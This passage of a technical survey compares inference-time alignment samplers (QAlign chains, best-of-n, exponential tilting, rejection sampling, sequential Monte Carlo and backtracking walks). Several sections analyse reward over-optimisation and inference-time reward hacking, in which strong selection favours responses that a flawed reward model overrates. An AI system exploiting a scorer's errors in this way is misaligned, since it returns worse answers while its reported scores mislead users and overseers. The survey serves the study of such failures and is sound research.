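One possible explanation is that β was calibrated on GSM8K, and the scores of open-ended responses may vary much more. If s were 3 on IFEval, a few responses would dominate the weighted vote. But when a single response dominates, the vote returns that response, as best-of-n does, and best-of-n scored 59.3. Concentrated weights alone therefore don't explain the last ten points. A large s would also slow down the chain.

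This may also mean that the chain had not reached its target. It starts from an ordinary sample and tends to keep the beginning of the text, so its early decisions resemble those of ordinary voting, which scored 72.6. Best-of-n's poor result shows that high rewards were a bad guide on IFEval. If the target was bad as well, stopping short of it would have helped. QAlign's score would then be evidence for short chains but would provide little evidence about the target itself.

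The calculation may also contain a mistake. The weights might have had the wrong scale, or the reward model might have received the independent samples in a different format. The released script that computes final answers has its own setting for β, which defaults to 1, whereas the chain used 0.5. Leaving it at 1, however, would have made the votes more equal and should have moved the result toward the 72.6 of ordinary voting.

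The similarity measure, ROUGE-1, also adds some noise because it counts shared words, while many IFEval instructions concern format or length. Two responses can share nearly all their words even if only one follows an instruction to avoid commas. Minimum Bayes risk gives them nearly the same score, so small changes in the weights may decide which one it picks. But this applies to both methods, and ordinary voting still scored 72.6.

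The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations, but the stored scores could be. The effective sample size for each prompt would show whether the weights had collapsed. One could also compare the chain's average reward with the weighted average over the independent samples. If both methods had reached the target, the two averages would agree.

Chains have one proven advantage over weighting, but for the different task of returning a single response from M independent drafts. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, compare two ways of doing this. *Importance resampling* picks one draft with probability proportional to its weight. The alternative runs an independence Metropolis–Hastings chain through the drafts and returns the one where it ends. They prove that for every M, the chain's output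 distribution is at least as close to the target as that of importance resampling, by KL divergence, total variation distance and a family of similar measures.

If two texts have equal base probabilities and one has three times the weight of the other, the target gives the higher-weighted text a probability of 75%. With two drafts, the chain returns that text 66.7% of the time and importance resampling returns it 62.5% of the time. The theorem applies to tilted targets but not to votes or to chains that keep prefixes, so it can't explain the results on IFEval.

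### Replications and extensions

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on the five benchmarks. The llm-samplers library includes a version of QAlign, but it can cut the text inside the prompt, so it would not reproduce the published method. Researchers have mostly built on the idea or looked for faster ways to reach the same target. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise chains in *ETS* for their slow, repeated calls to the language model, and instead guide the text as the model generates it. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) keeps the accept-or-reject rule but uses it to repair low-scoring texts in a group that the model is generating in parallel.

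Kurennoy and colleagues use a chain to combine several preferences. Suppose one model is trained to be accurate and another to be brief, and each exactly matches the tilted target for its own reward, with the same base model and β. Raising their probabilities for a whole response to the powers w and 1 − w, multiplying the results and normalising gives the tilted target for the weighted average of the two rewards. A user could then change the balance between accuracy and brevity by changing w, without retraining or using a reward model during sampling.

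The obstacle is again that nobody can sample from this product exactly, token by token. The decoder multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities instead, rescales them to sum to 1 at every position, and records the sum before rescaling. A low sum means that the models disagree about the next token. If ρ(y) is the product of these sums over the whole response, the chain accepts a new draft with probability

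α = min{1, ρ(y′)/ρ(y)}

This correction has the same form as the one for grammar-constrained decoding, but with disagreement between models in place of forbidden tokens. On problems small enough to compute every probability, the first chain step removed about 70–95% of the average divergence from the target. Long responses remain difficult because the number of drafts needed can grow exponentially with length.

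*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies suffix proposals to models that answer questions about images. It multiplies the power distribution with γ = 4 by three terms that were designed by hand, not learned from human comparisons. The first lowers the weight of tokens that would be more probable if the model couldn't see the image, the second penalises uncertainty about the next token, and the third discourages repetition and very short answers.

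With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 54.6%. The power distribution alone reached 53.4%, so the additional terms contributed less than half of the gain. Adding only the uncertainty penalty to the power distribution lowered the average to 51.3%, below the unmodified model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this drop to the penalty favouring confident mistakes, so a hand-made score can evidently steer a chain toward wrong answers, as a learned one can.

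The chain used 22 to 24 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, counting each token twice because the model had to process it with and without the image. One variant follows solution plans from a database and rewrites only the latest part of an answer. It used 15 to 18 times as many tokens as greedy decoding and scored 54.3%. Models trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point averaged between 53.0% and 56.1%.

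The largest single gain was for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rose from 65.3% to 73.2% on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. But Jiang and colleagues also list a published score of 70.9% for the unmodified model, which would reduce the gain from 7.9 points to 2.3.

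## Sampling compared with picking the highest-scoring answer

Best-of-n had the lowest average in the QAlign experiments with a general reward model. Faria and Smith attribute this to over-optimisation, arguing that best-of-n selects answers with ever higher scores as n grows, whereas a chain converges to one target distribution. But best-of-n also samples from a fixed distribution for any given n, so one can compare the two methods at equal optimisation strength.

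### The distribution of best-of-n

Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if all n drafts score no higher than y and at least one of them is y. If no two texts have the same score, this gives

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For the three translations A, B and C, F is 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, and best-of-16 with probabilities 0.00, 0.19 and 0.81. Under the tilted target at β = 1, the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so best-of-4 returns C as often as sampling from that target would, but A about half as often.

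Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. If C's score rose from 2 to 10, best-of-4 would return each answer with the same probability as before, while the tilted target would give C more than 99.9% of the probability.

When each individual text is improbable, best-of-n returns a text y with probability close to n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · p(y). Since F(y) is at most 1, best-of-n never multiplies a text's probability by more than n. Writing Fⁿ⁻¹ as exp((n − 1) log F) shows that best-of-n is also a tilted target, with log F as the score and β = 1/(n − 1). This score is never above zero, however high the reward model's scores are.

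The KL divergence follows from the same formula. If we describe each text by its percentile u = F(y), the base model's percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and those of best-of-n have density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.9 for n = 128 and 5.9 for n = 1,024.

Many papers used this expression as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the expression is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest text is much smaller than 1. Long chat responses usually meet this condition,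 but a short translation with a probability of 1% doesn't, even at n = 16.

### The β that corresponds to n

Faria and Smith argue that best-of-n roughly imitates the usual tilted target, with a β that shrinks as n grows. They assume that every response has its own score and that the base model's scores form two bell curves, one of which dominates the upper tail. With a single bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classical result on extreme values gives the most common best score among n drafts, for large n:

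μ + σ · [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))]

The tilted target's scores are centred at μ + σ²/β, so the two centres coincide when σ/β equals the expression in square brackets. For n = 1,024, that expression is 3.72 − 0.60 = 3.12, so the matching β is 0.32σ.

| n | Most common best score above μ | Matching β | KL of best-of-n | KL of the tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.9σ | 0.52σ | 2.5 | 1.8 |
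| 128 | 2.5σ | 0.41σ | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 3.1σ | 0.32σ | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 3.5σ | 0.28σ | 7.3 | 6.2 |

With two clusters, n has to be multiplied by the dominant cluster's share of the drafts. If that share is 30%, 1,024 drafts count as 307.

The two score distributions match only at their centres, as Faria and Smith acknowledge. The best score among 1,024 drafts has a standard deviation of about 0.35σ, whereas the tilted target keeps the base model's full σ. At the matching β, 16% of the tilted target's probability lies on texts that score more than 4.1σ above the base model's mean, while best-of-1,024 returns such a text about 2% of the time. If the scorer is least reliable at extreme scores, the tilted target is more exposed to its errors.

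### Unequal strength in the QAlign comparison

QAlign's acceptance rate implies that s = σ/β is between about 1 and 1.5, compared with about 3.1 for best-of-1,024. An s in that range gives the same average score as best-of-4 to best-of-9. The published comparison is therefore between mild and very strong optimisation of the same reward model.

QAlign also chooses its answer by a vote over the whole chain, while best-of-n returns a single text. So some of the 26-point gap on MATH500 may come from voting and some from the milder β, and perhaps little from the Markov chain.

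The stored samples would be enough to separate these effects. Lowering β in weighted voting gradually turns it into best-of-n, so plotting accuracy against β would show where accuracy falls. One could also compare single draws at QAlign's β with best-of-4 and best-of-9. Faria and Smith did neither, but their curves show that best-of-n began to decline at a smaller n with the general reward model than with the one they built for mathematics. Best-of-n would have been a stronger baseline at the n where its accuracy peaked.

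The experiments with entropy-based cuts in *Reasoning with Sampling* did compare the chain with best-of-n at the same number of tokens, and the chain did better in most settings. But that chain samples from the power distribution, so the result is only weak evidence about sampling toward external scores.

### Over-optimisation in best-of-n

The standard experiment on over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with a smaller model's scores and measured the gold score of the response it picked.

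The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the base model's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

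Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in quality. If the score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and quality is also normally distributed, then each extra point of score raises quality on average by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. The scores would then overstate the quality of the responses best-of-n picks, but best-of-n would never make the responses worse on average.

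Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the exact condition for a fall. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the score. The expected quality under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 64, nearly half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and for large n, Q has to fall near the top. A reward model can therefore rank responses well on average and still fail under best-of-n, because it may fail only on the highest-scoring 1% of responses.

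Such failures were rare in their tests on real responses. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, they occurred only in code generation. In a separate test, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a Tülu reward model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at n = 256. Best-of-n's collapse on MATH-500 in the QAlign experiments is thus not typical for several hundred answers per problem.

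### More computation, same target

The argument that sampling resists over-optimisation is that extra computation brings a chain closer to a fixed target, and a fixed β keeps that target near the base model, where the scorer's errors can't do much harm. Rohatgi and colleagues also prefer sampling to maximisation, partly because Puri and colleagues found sampling more robust when the scorer of partial texts is imperfect.

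The target stays fixed, but a chain takes time to reach it, starting at the base model and moving toward higher scores. If quality peaks somewhere between the base model and the target, a longer run can pass the peak, just as a larger n can when picking the highest-scoring of n answers. Early in such a run, quality and score rise together, so the results look reassuring.

One can also sample from a fixed target without a chain. With 1,024 drafts, one could run best-of-8 on 128 batches and take a vote among the winners. Doubling the number of drafts would double the number of votes without changing the strength of optimisation. It is important to control that strength separately from the amount of computation, which ordinary best-of-n cannot do because n sets both. Weighted voting also separates them, but that did not protect it on GSM-Symbolic.

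### How far a fixed β moves the model

The tilted target maximises the expected score minus β times the divergence, so it does at least as well on that measure as the base model. This implies

KL(h‖p) ≤ (rise in expected score)/β

A fixed β limits the shift if the scores have a limited range, but the limit depends on the prompt. With β = 0.5 and normally distributed scores, the divergence is 0.5 nats for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8 nats for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 2. QAlign used a single β, so the size of the shift may have differed greatly across its five benchmarks.

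The divergence of best-of-n stays below log n − (n − 1)/n for every prompt, whatever the scale of the scores. The pure target has no comparable limit, so the argument doesn't apply to QUEST's main translation experiments.

A β that is too low can over-optimise in the same way as an n that is too high. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem for both methods, which says that as the strength of optimisation grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality. That is too general, because true quality can turn several times if the scorer's reliability goes back and forth near the top. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version for best-of-n, in which V turns no more often than Q does.

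In an example with the tilted target, half of the base model's responses are good, with true quality 1, and half are bad, with true quality 0. The scorer adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good responses and 2 for bad ones, perhaps because it was trained on few bad responses of that kind. The average weight of responses with quality q and error standard deviation τ is exp(q/β + τ²/(2β²)).

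| β | Average weight, good | Average weight, bad | Share of good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 51% |
| 1 | 3.08 | 7.39 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 2,981 | 0.4% |

In the exponent, quality is divided by β, but the spread of the errors is divided by β². Lowering β therefore eventually raises the weight of responses with unreliable scores more than that of good responses. A chain that converged perfectly at β = 0.5 would return almost only bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove a corresponding result for best-of-n, showing that with a large n it can do worse than a random pick if errors are normally distributed but largest for bad responses.

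### When a small shift still does harm

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how scoring errors grow under selection. They measure a reward model by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the base model's own responses. If a method multiplies the probability of each text by a weight w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error among the responses it returns:

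average error ≤ ε · √(average of w² under the base model)

The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, for best-of-n, and exp(s²) for the tilted target with normal scores. The table compares the two methods at equal average scores.

| Method | Rise in average score | KL in nats | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.03σ | 0.64 | 1.5ε |
| Tilted target | 1.03σ | 0.53 | 1.7ε |
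| Best-of-1,024 | 3.25σ | 5.9 | 23ε |
| Tilted target | 3.25σ | 5.3 | 195ε |

The tilted target reaches a given score with less divergence because it is the distribution that minimises divergence for that score. But its worst case is worse, and the difference becomes large under strong optimisation. If sampling is safer in practice, it is because people use a mild β.

These limits describe an unlucky case in which the errors fall on the texts that the method favours. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist for best-of-n. In their analysis, a larger n makes a good response among the drafts more likely, but the possible loss from errors grows as √n · ε. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can lose on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method loses on the order of ε. They also cite a proof that the tilted target can miss this guarantee for every choice of β.

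When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, divergence from the base model no longer indicates how much harm is done. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Suppose that one response in 10¹² scores above a million by mistake. Raising the share of these responses to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score but increases the divergence by only about 0.00015 nats. True quality doesn't improve, because the other responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

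The tilted target is a different distribution from the one in this proof. If the scores are heavy-tailed and have no upper limit, its normalising constant is infinite, so the target doesn't exist. Capping the scores fixes this, but mistaken high scores can still dominate the target unless the cap is low compared with β. Suppose that one response in a million gets a mistaken score of 20 and all others score 0. At β = 2, the mistakes make up 2% of the target, at a divergence of only 0.19 nats. At β = 1, they make up 99.8%. Best-of-1,024 would return a mistake about 0.1% of the time. A chain of 1,024 steps would probably never propose one either, but it would avoid them only because it had not converged to the target.

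The evidence on actual reward models is more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. If 1% of responses used the best sequence they found, the KL divergence would be 13 nats and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises quality without limit. But they think real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the example with unreliable scores for bad responses shows that the result depends heavily on independence.

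### Tilting and best-of-n on the same responses

The most direct comparison is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 128 prompts. They applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to the same responses and recorded the highest gold score each method reached at any strength.

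For both methods, the peak grew in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This curve fit both methods almost equally well. With the smallest reward model, R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) was 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting, and with the largest it was 0.972 and 0.970. This is evidence against a basic difference in how the two methods respond to a better or worse reward model. It doesn't show that their peaks are equally high, since two curves can have the same shape at different heights. The design also makes the methods more alike than they need to be. As β goes to zero, tilting a pool of 8,192 responses becomes best-of-8,192, so tilting could never reach the rarer texts that produce its worst case.

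Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit that applies to any method of selection. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and K is the divergence from the base model, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)})

where ρ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(1 + 2ρM), the comparisons contain no further information to exploit. With 300,000 comparisons and ρ = 0.001, that point comes at 6.4 nats, slightly above the 5.9 of best-of-1,024. Nobody knows ρ for a real reward model, so the formula can't set β by itself, but it does suggest that β should depend on how much preference data went into the scorer.

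The reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Adding a KL penalty, which makes the tilted target the exact solution of the training objective, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Softer selection

If mild optimisation protects quality, simpler methods than a Markov chain should be able to provide it. One is *soft best-of-n*, which is importance resampling with weights exp(r/β). Khalaf and colleagues propose another, *Best-of-Poisson*, which generates a random number of drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence exceeds that of the tilted target with the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. They also give a procedure for finding the optimisation strength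 at which true quality peaks, but it needs true ratings for a sample of responses.

The gains from soft selection have been modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and a scorer that misjudged how strongly the robot responds. When the robot responded less than expected, soft selection at β = 1/16 raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the robot responded more than expected, β = 1/8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. No single β was best for both measures under every type of error.

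Capping n may work as well as soft selection. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to detect a decline among the top-scoring responses and choose a cap, then checked it on the other half. Their results were competitive with soft selection.

Huang and colleagues change the penalty from the KL divergence to the χ² divergence, which depends directly on the average of w² and therefore on the quantity that limits the damage from errors. In the resulting target, a text's weight is zero below a threshold score and grows linearly above it. If the maximum reward is ten times β, drawing from this target by simple rejection takes on the order of 10 drafts, whereas drawing from the tilted target may take e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They prove that the method attains the best possible guarantee and that this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of drafts grows.

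In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the χ² method mainly helped when the reward model was poor. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because they chose its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

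Which method is best in theory depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the win rate, the probability that a response beats a competing one, instead of the expected reward. By that measure, best-of-n is already optimal when n is chosen well, and the χ² method can be suboptimal. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautious the selection is based on how the scores of the base model's responses are distributed near their maximum.

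## Other ways to draw from the same distribution

A Markov chain over complete texts is one way to sample from the tilted distribution, which sets how often each text should appear. Other methods reject some complete drafts, steer the model during generation, or resample from a pool of unfinished texts. The methods differ mainly in the information they need and in how their errors grow with the length of the text.

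### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling comes from the Bayesian reading of the target. It keeps each draft from the base model with probability exp((r(y) − c)/β), where c is the highest possible score, and every text it keeps is an exact draw from the tilted target. It needs no warm-up and can generate all the drafts in parallel.

On average, the method keeps a share Z/exp(c/β) of the drafts. If some text reaches the score c, this share is 1/M, where M is the largest importance weight, so each text kept takes M drafts on average. For the three translations A, B and C at β = 1, M is 3.43, which is why about 29% of the drafts were kept. Rohatgi and colleagues call M the *sequence-level coverage coefficient*. It is small if the base model fairly often writes the texts that are most likely under the target distribution.

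Nobody knows the highest score a reward model can give. If c is below it, the rule keeps every draft that scores above c, so the method samples from the tilted target for a score capped at c. The cap may even help, since extreme scores are often mistakes.

The worst-case bound for a chain that regenerates the whole text at every step also depends on M, so a base model that matches the target distribution poorly is a problem for both methods. However, the chain can be run without knowing c, and it always has a text to return, whereas rejection sampling with a limited number of proposals may return nothing.

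M can be enormous even when each token is easy to get right. Suppose the base model picks the right token half the time at each of 30 positions, and only a fully correct text has any weight. M is then 2³⁰, or about a billion drafts. If a program could check each token as it appeared and redraw the wrong ones, the whole text would take 60 token draws on average. The largest ratio for a single token, which Rohatgi and colleagues call *action-level coverage*, is 2 here. Information about unfinished texts can therefore reduce the work exponentially.

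### The value of an unfinished text

The right information is the average that appears in the exact rule for sampling token by token, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of the prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues call it the *value* of the prefix, V(prefix). For a complete text, V is exp(r/β). For the empty text, it is Z. In this notation, the rule draws each token v with probability

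p(v | prefix) · V(prefix + v) / V(prefix)

These probabilities sum to 1 because V(prefix) is the average of V over the next token. When we multiply them over a whole text, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next factor's denominator, leaving p(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the tilted target.

V is an average of exponentials, so it is quite different from the average score. Suppose β = 1 and one opening always leads to a score of 3, while another leads to a score of 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. Their values of V are about 20 and 41, so exact sampling favours the second opening by two to one, other things being equal. A model that predicts the average final score would wrongly favour the first.

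Always picking the token with the highest value can earn little reward, even when V is known. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which a text's weight is its reward. One first token leads to a tiny but certain reward, and the other leads to a full reward in rare cases. With texts of 20 tokens, always picking the token with the highest value earns a reward of about 0.002, while sampling from the target earns at least 1/3 on average.

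Researchers commonly train a network to estimate V using texts generated by the base model. They cut the texts at various points, and the network learns to predict exp(r/β) of the full text from the part before the cut.

### How small errors grow

Rohatgi and colleagues show small errors adding up in an example with three symbols, a, b and c. The base model writes N symbols, each equally likely to be a, b or c. A text has weight 1 if it contains no c and weight 0 otherwise, so the target is uniform over all strings of a's and b's of length N. The true value of a prefix without a c is (2/3) to the power of the number of symbols still to come.

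Suppose that the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last symbol is an a, and is otherwise correct. The token-by-token sampler then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, that is 52.4%. This bias is hard to notice in a short text, but the surplus of a's grows in proportion to the text's length N, while the natural variation in their number grows only with √N. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for 100 symbols, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

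In their other example, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the weight of the text by e, so the target contains 73% ones. The estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one symbol earlier, which is never off by more than a factor of 2. But this estimate is the same whichever symbol comes next, so the score has no effect and the sampler writes 50% ones.

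Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors in the estimates do not grow with the length of the text if the estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they are the exact values for some other score. Ordinary regression does not ensure that a network's estimates are consistent.

### A population of partial texts

*Sequential Monte Carlo* guards against bad estimates by developing many texts at once. In its simplest form, each round has three steps:

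1. Let the base model add one token to every partial text.
2. Give each text the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix), where V̂ is the estimated value. When the text is complete, exp(r/β) takes the place of the estimate in the numerator.
3. Draw a new population of the same size from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

The last step, *resampling*, copies promising texts and drops poor ones. Suppose six of ten partial translations start with A's first word and four start with the word that B and C share. With exact values, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 3.89, so after resampling, on average 2.8 start with A's word and 7.2 with the shared one, which matches the proportions in the target distribution.

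Without resampling, the weights of a text multiply to exp(r/β) times a constant, regardless of the intermediate estimates, so the method reduces to the weighting used in weighted majority voting. With resampling, the method still converges to the tilted target as the population grows, and bad estimates only increase the population size it needs. With a small population, however, it can drop the beginning of an excellent text before its quality is apparent, and it cannot recover that beginning later.

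Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained the estimates for this purpose in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Statisticians call these estimates *twists*, and the ideal twist is proportional to V. Training raises the twist for prefixes of texts drawn approximately from the target and lowers it for prefixes that are likely under the current twists.

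The main test used a deliberately rare event. A small model wrote children's stories, and the target contained only those that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one, and plain weighting of base-model drafts usually found none. Resampling with learned twists came close to exact sampling but needed a large population. Using the twists earlier, by multiplying the base model's probability for each token by the twist before drawing, was far more efficient. Resampling then made no visible difference.

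Zhao and colleagues also measured how far single texts generated with twists were from three targets, and compared them with language models trained to imitate the same targets. For one-star reviews, the twists came closest, with a KL divergence from the sampler to the target of 0.55, against 1.04 for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. For a milder version of the toxicity task, the two methods had similar results. When the model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given ending, both the twists (23.9) and direct training on exact samples from the target (13.3) did poorly. These experiments all used small models and short texts.

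The method behind these numbers matters for every sampler in this field. The population's weights give an estimate of log Z that is too low on average. Inserting one exact sample from the target into the population makes the estimate too high on average. The gap between the two estimates is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the population sampler's output and the target. A small gap therefore shows that the output is close to the target, which a good R-hat does not show. The drawback is that the method needs an exact sample, which is usually unavailable.

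Rohatgi and colleagues noted in 2025 that these population methods typically had no guarantee for a finite amount of computation. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives simple criteria under which such guarantees hold, and a fundamental limit that applies to every method of this kind.

### Power-SMC

Sampling from the power distribution with a population of texts doesn't require learned twists, because the score is the model's own likelihood, which accumulates token by token. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses p(prefix)^γ as the target for each unfinished text.

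Among rules that don't look ahead, the provably best way to draw the next token is to sample at a token temperature of 1/γ. The weight for the step is then Σ p(v | prefix)^γ, whichever token is drawn. This weight is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. It is 1/8 when γ = 4 and two tokens each have probability 1/2.

These weights correct the error that a low token temperature introduces. In the earlier example with γ = 2, a token temperature of 0.5 gave word A a share of 38% instead of the correct 55%. Texts that began with B have two equally likely continuations at the next token, so they get a weight of 1/2, while those that began with A have only one and keep a weight of 1. This raises A's share to 55%.

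Azizi and colleagues ran 64 texts in parallel with γ = 4. They checked the weights every 64 tokens and resampled if the effective sample size was below half the population. They also raised the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences in confidence would not eliminate most of the population. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, and running time relative to ordinary sampling.

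| Model | Low token temperature | Metropolis–Hastings | Power-SMC | Time, Metropolis–Hastings | Time, Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.8 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 19.3 | 1.6 |

The two samplers have similar accuracy, as they should, since they have the same target. Power-SMC has a much shorter waiting time, but it generates more text. It writes 64 texts to return one, while Karan and Du's chain wrote about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A graphics processor that serves one user has room to generate the 64 texts in parallel. On a busy server already filled with other people's requests, the extra texts would add much more time.

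In an ablation with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the low token temperature alone gave 69.0%. Weighting 64 texts and drawing one at the end gave 72.6%, and resampling along the way raised this to 76.2%. So redirecting effort partway through does help population methods. The four benchmarks were all easier than the AIME problems on which Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from power sampling, and sampling faster from the same distribution would not change that finding.

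### A random walk that can erase

Methods that keep a population of texts can remove a bad early token only by discarding its text in favour of others. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), works on a single text and can delete tokens as well as add them. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling.

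The walk starts from the empty text. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it makes one of these moves, with probability proportional to the weight:

- add token v, with weight p(v | prefix) · V̂(prefix + v)
- erase the last token, with weight V̂(prefix)

A complete text can only lose its last token, and the empty text can only grow.

In the delay example, this recovers the information that the token-by-token sampler did not use, because the estimates for the next symbols now show whether the latest symbol was a good one. When the walk moves, it goes forward 59% of the time after writing a 1, but 35% of the time after writing a 0, and otherwise erases the 0.

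The stationary distribution follows from detailed balance. Let p(prefix) be the base model's probability for a whole prefix, and let prefix + v be that prefix with one more token v. Multiplying p(prefix) by the weight for adding v gives p(prefix + v) · V̂(prefix + v), and so does multiplying p(prefix + v) by the weight for erasing v. The walk is therefore in balance if the probability of each text is proportional to its base probability times the sum of the weights of all moves away from it. A complete text has only one such move, with weight exp(r/β) if we use the true score there. Among complete texts, the stationary distribution is therefore exactly the tilted target, however wrong the estimates for unfinished texts are.

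Bad estimates can still slow the walk down or keep it away from complete texts. Even with exact values, a walk over texts of N tokens spends only 1/(2N) of its steps at complete texts, or one in 200 for N = 100.

The main theorem assumes that the true score is available for complete texts and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. After about N² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the walk's distribution over complete texts is within δ of the target. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so getting a complete one takes on the order of N repetitions. This brings the total to about N³ steps, which a small change to the walk reduces to N². The bound does not depend on the largest importance weight M, which makes it a large improvement on rejection sampling for long texts. However, N² is 10,000 for a text of 100 tokens,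 and each step requires value estimates for many possible next tokens.

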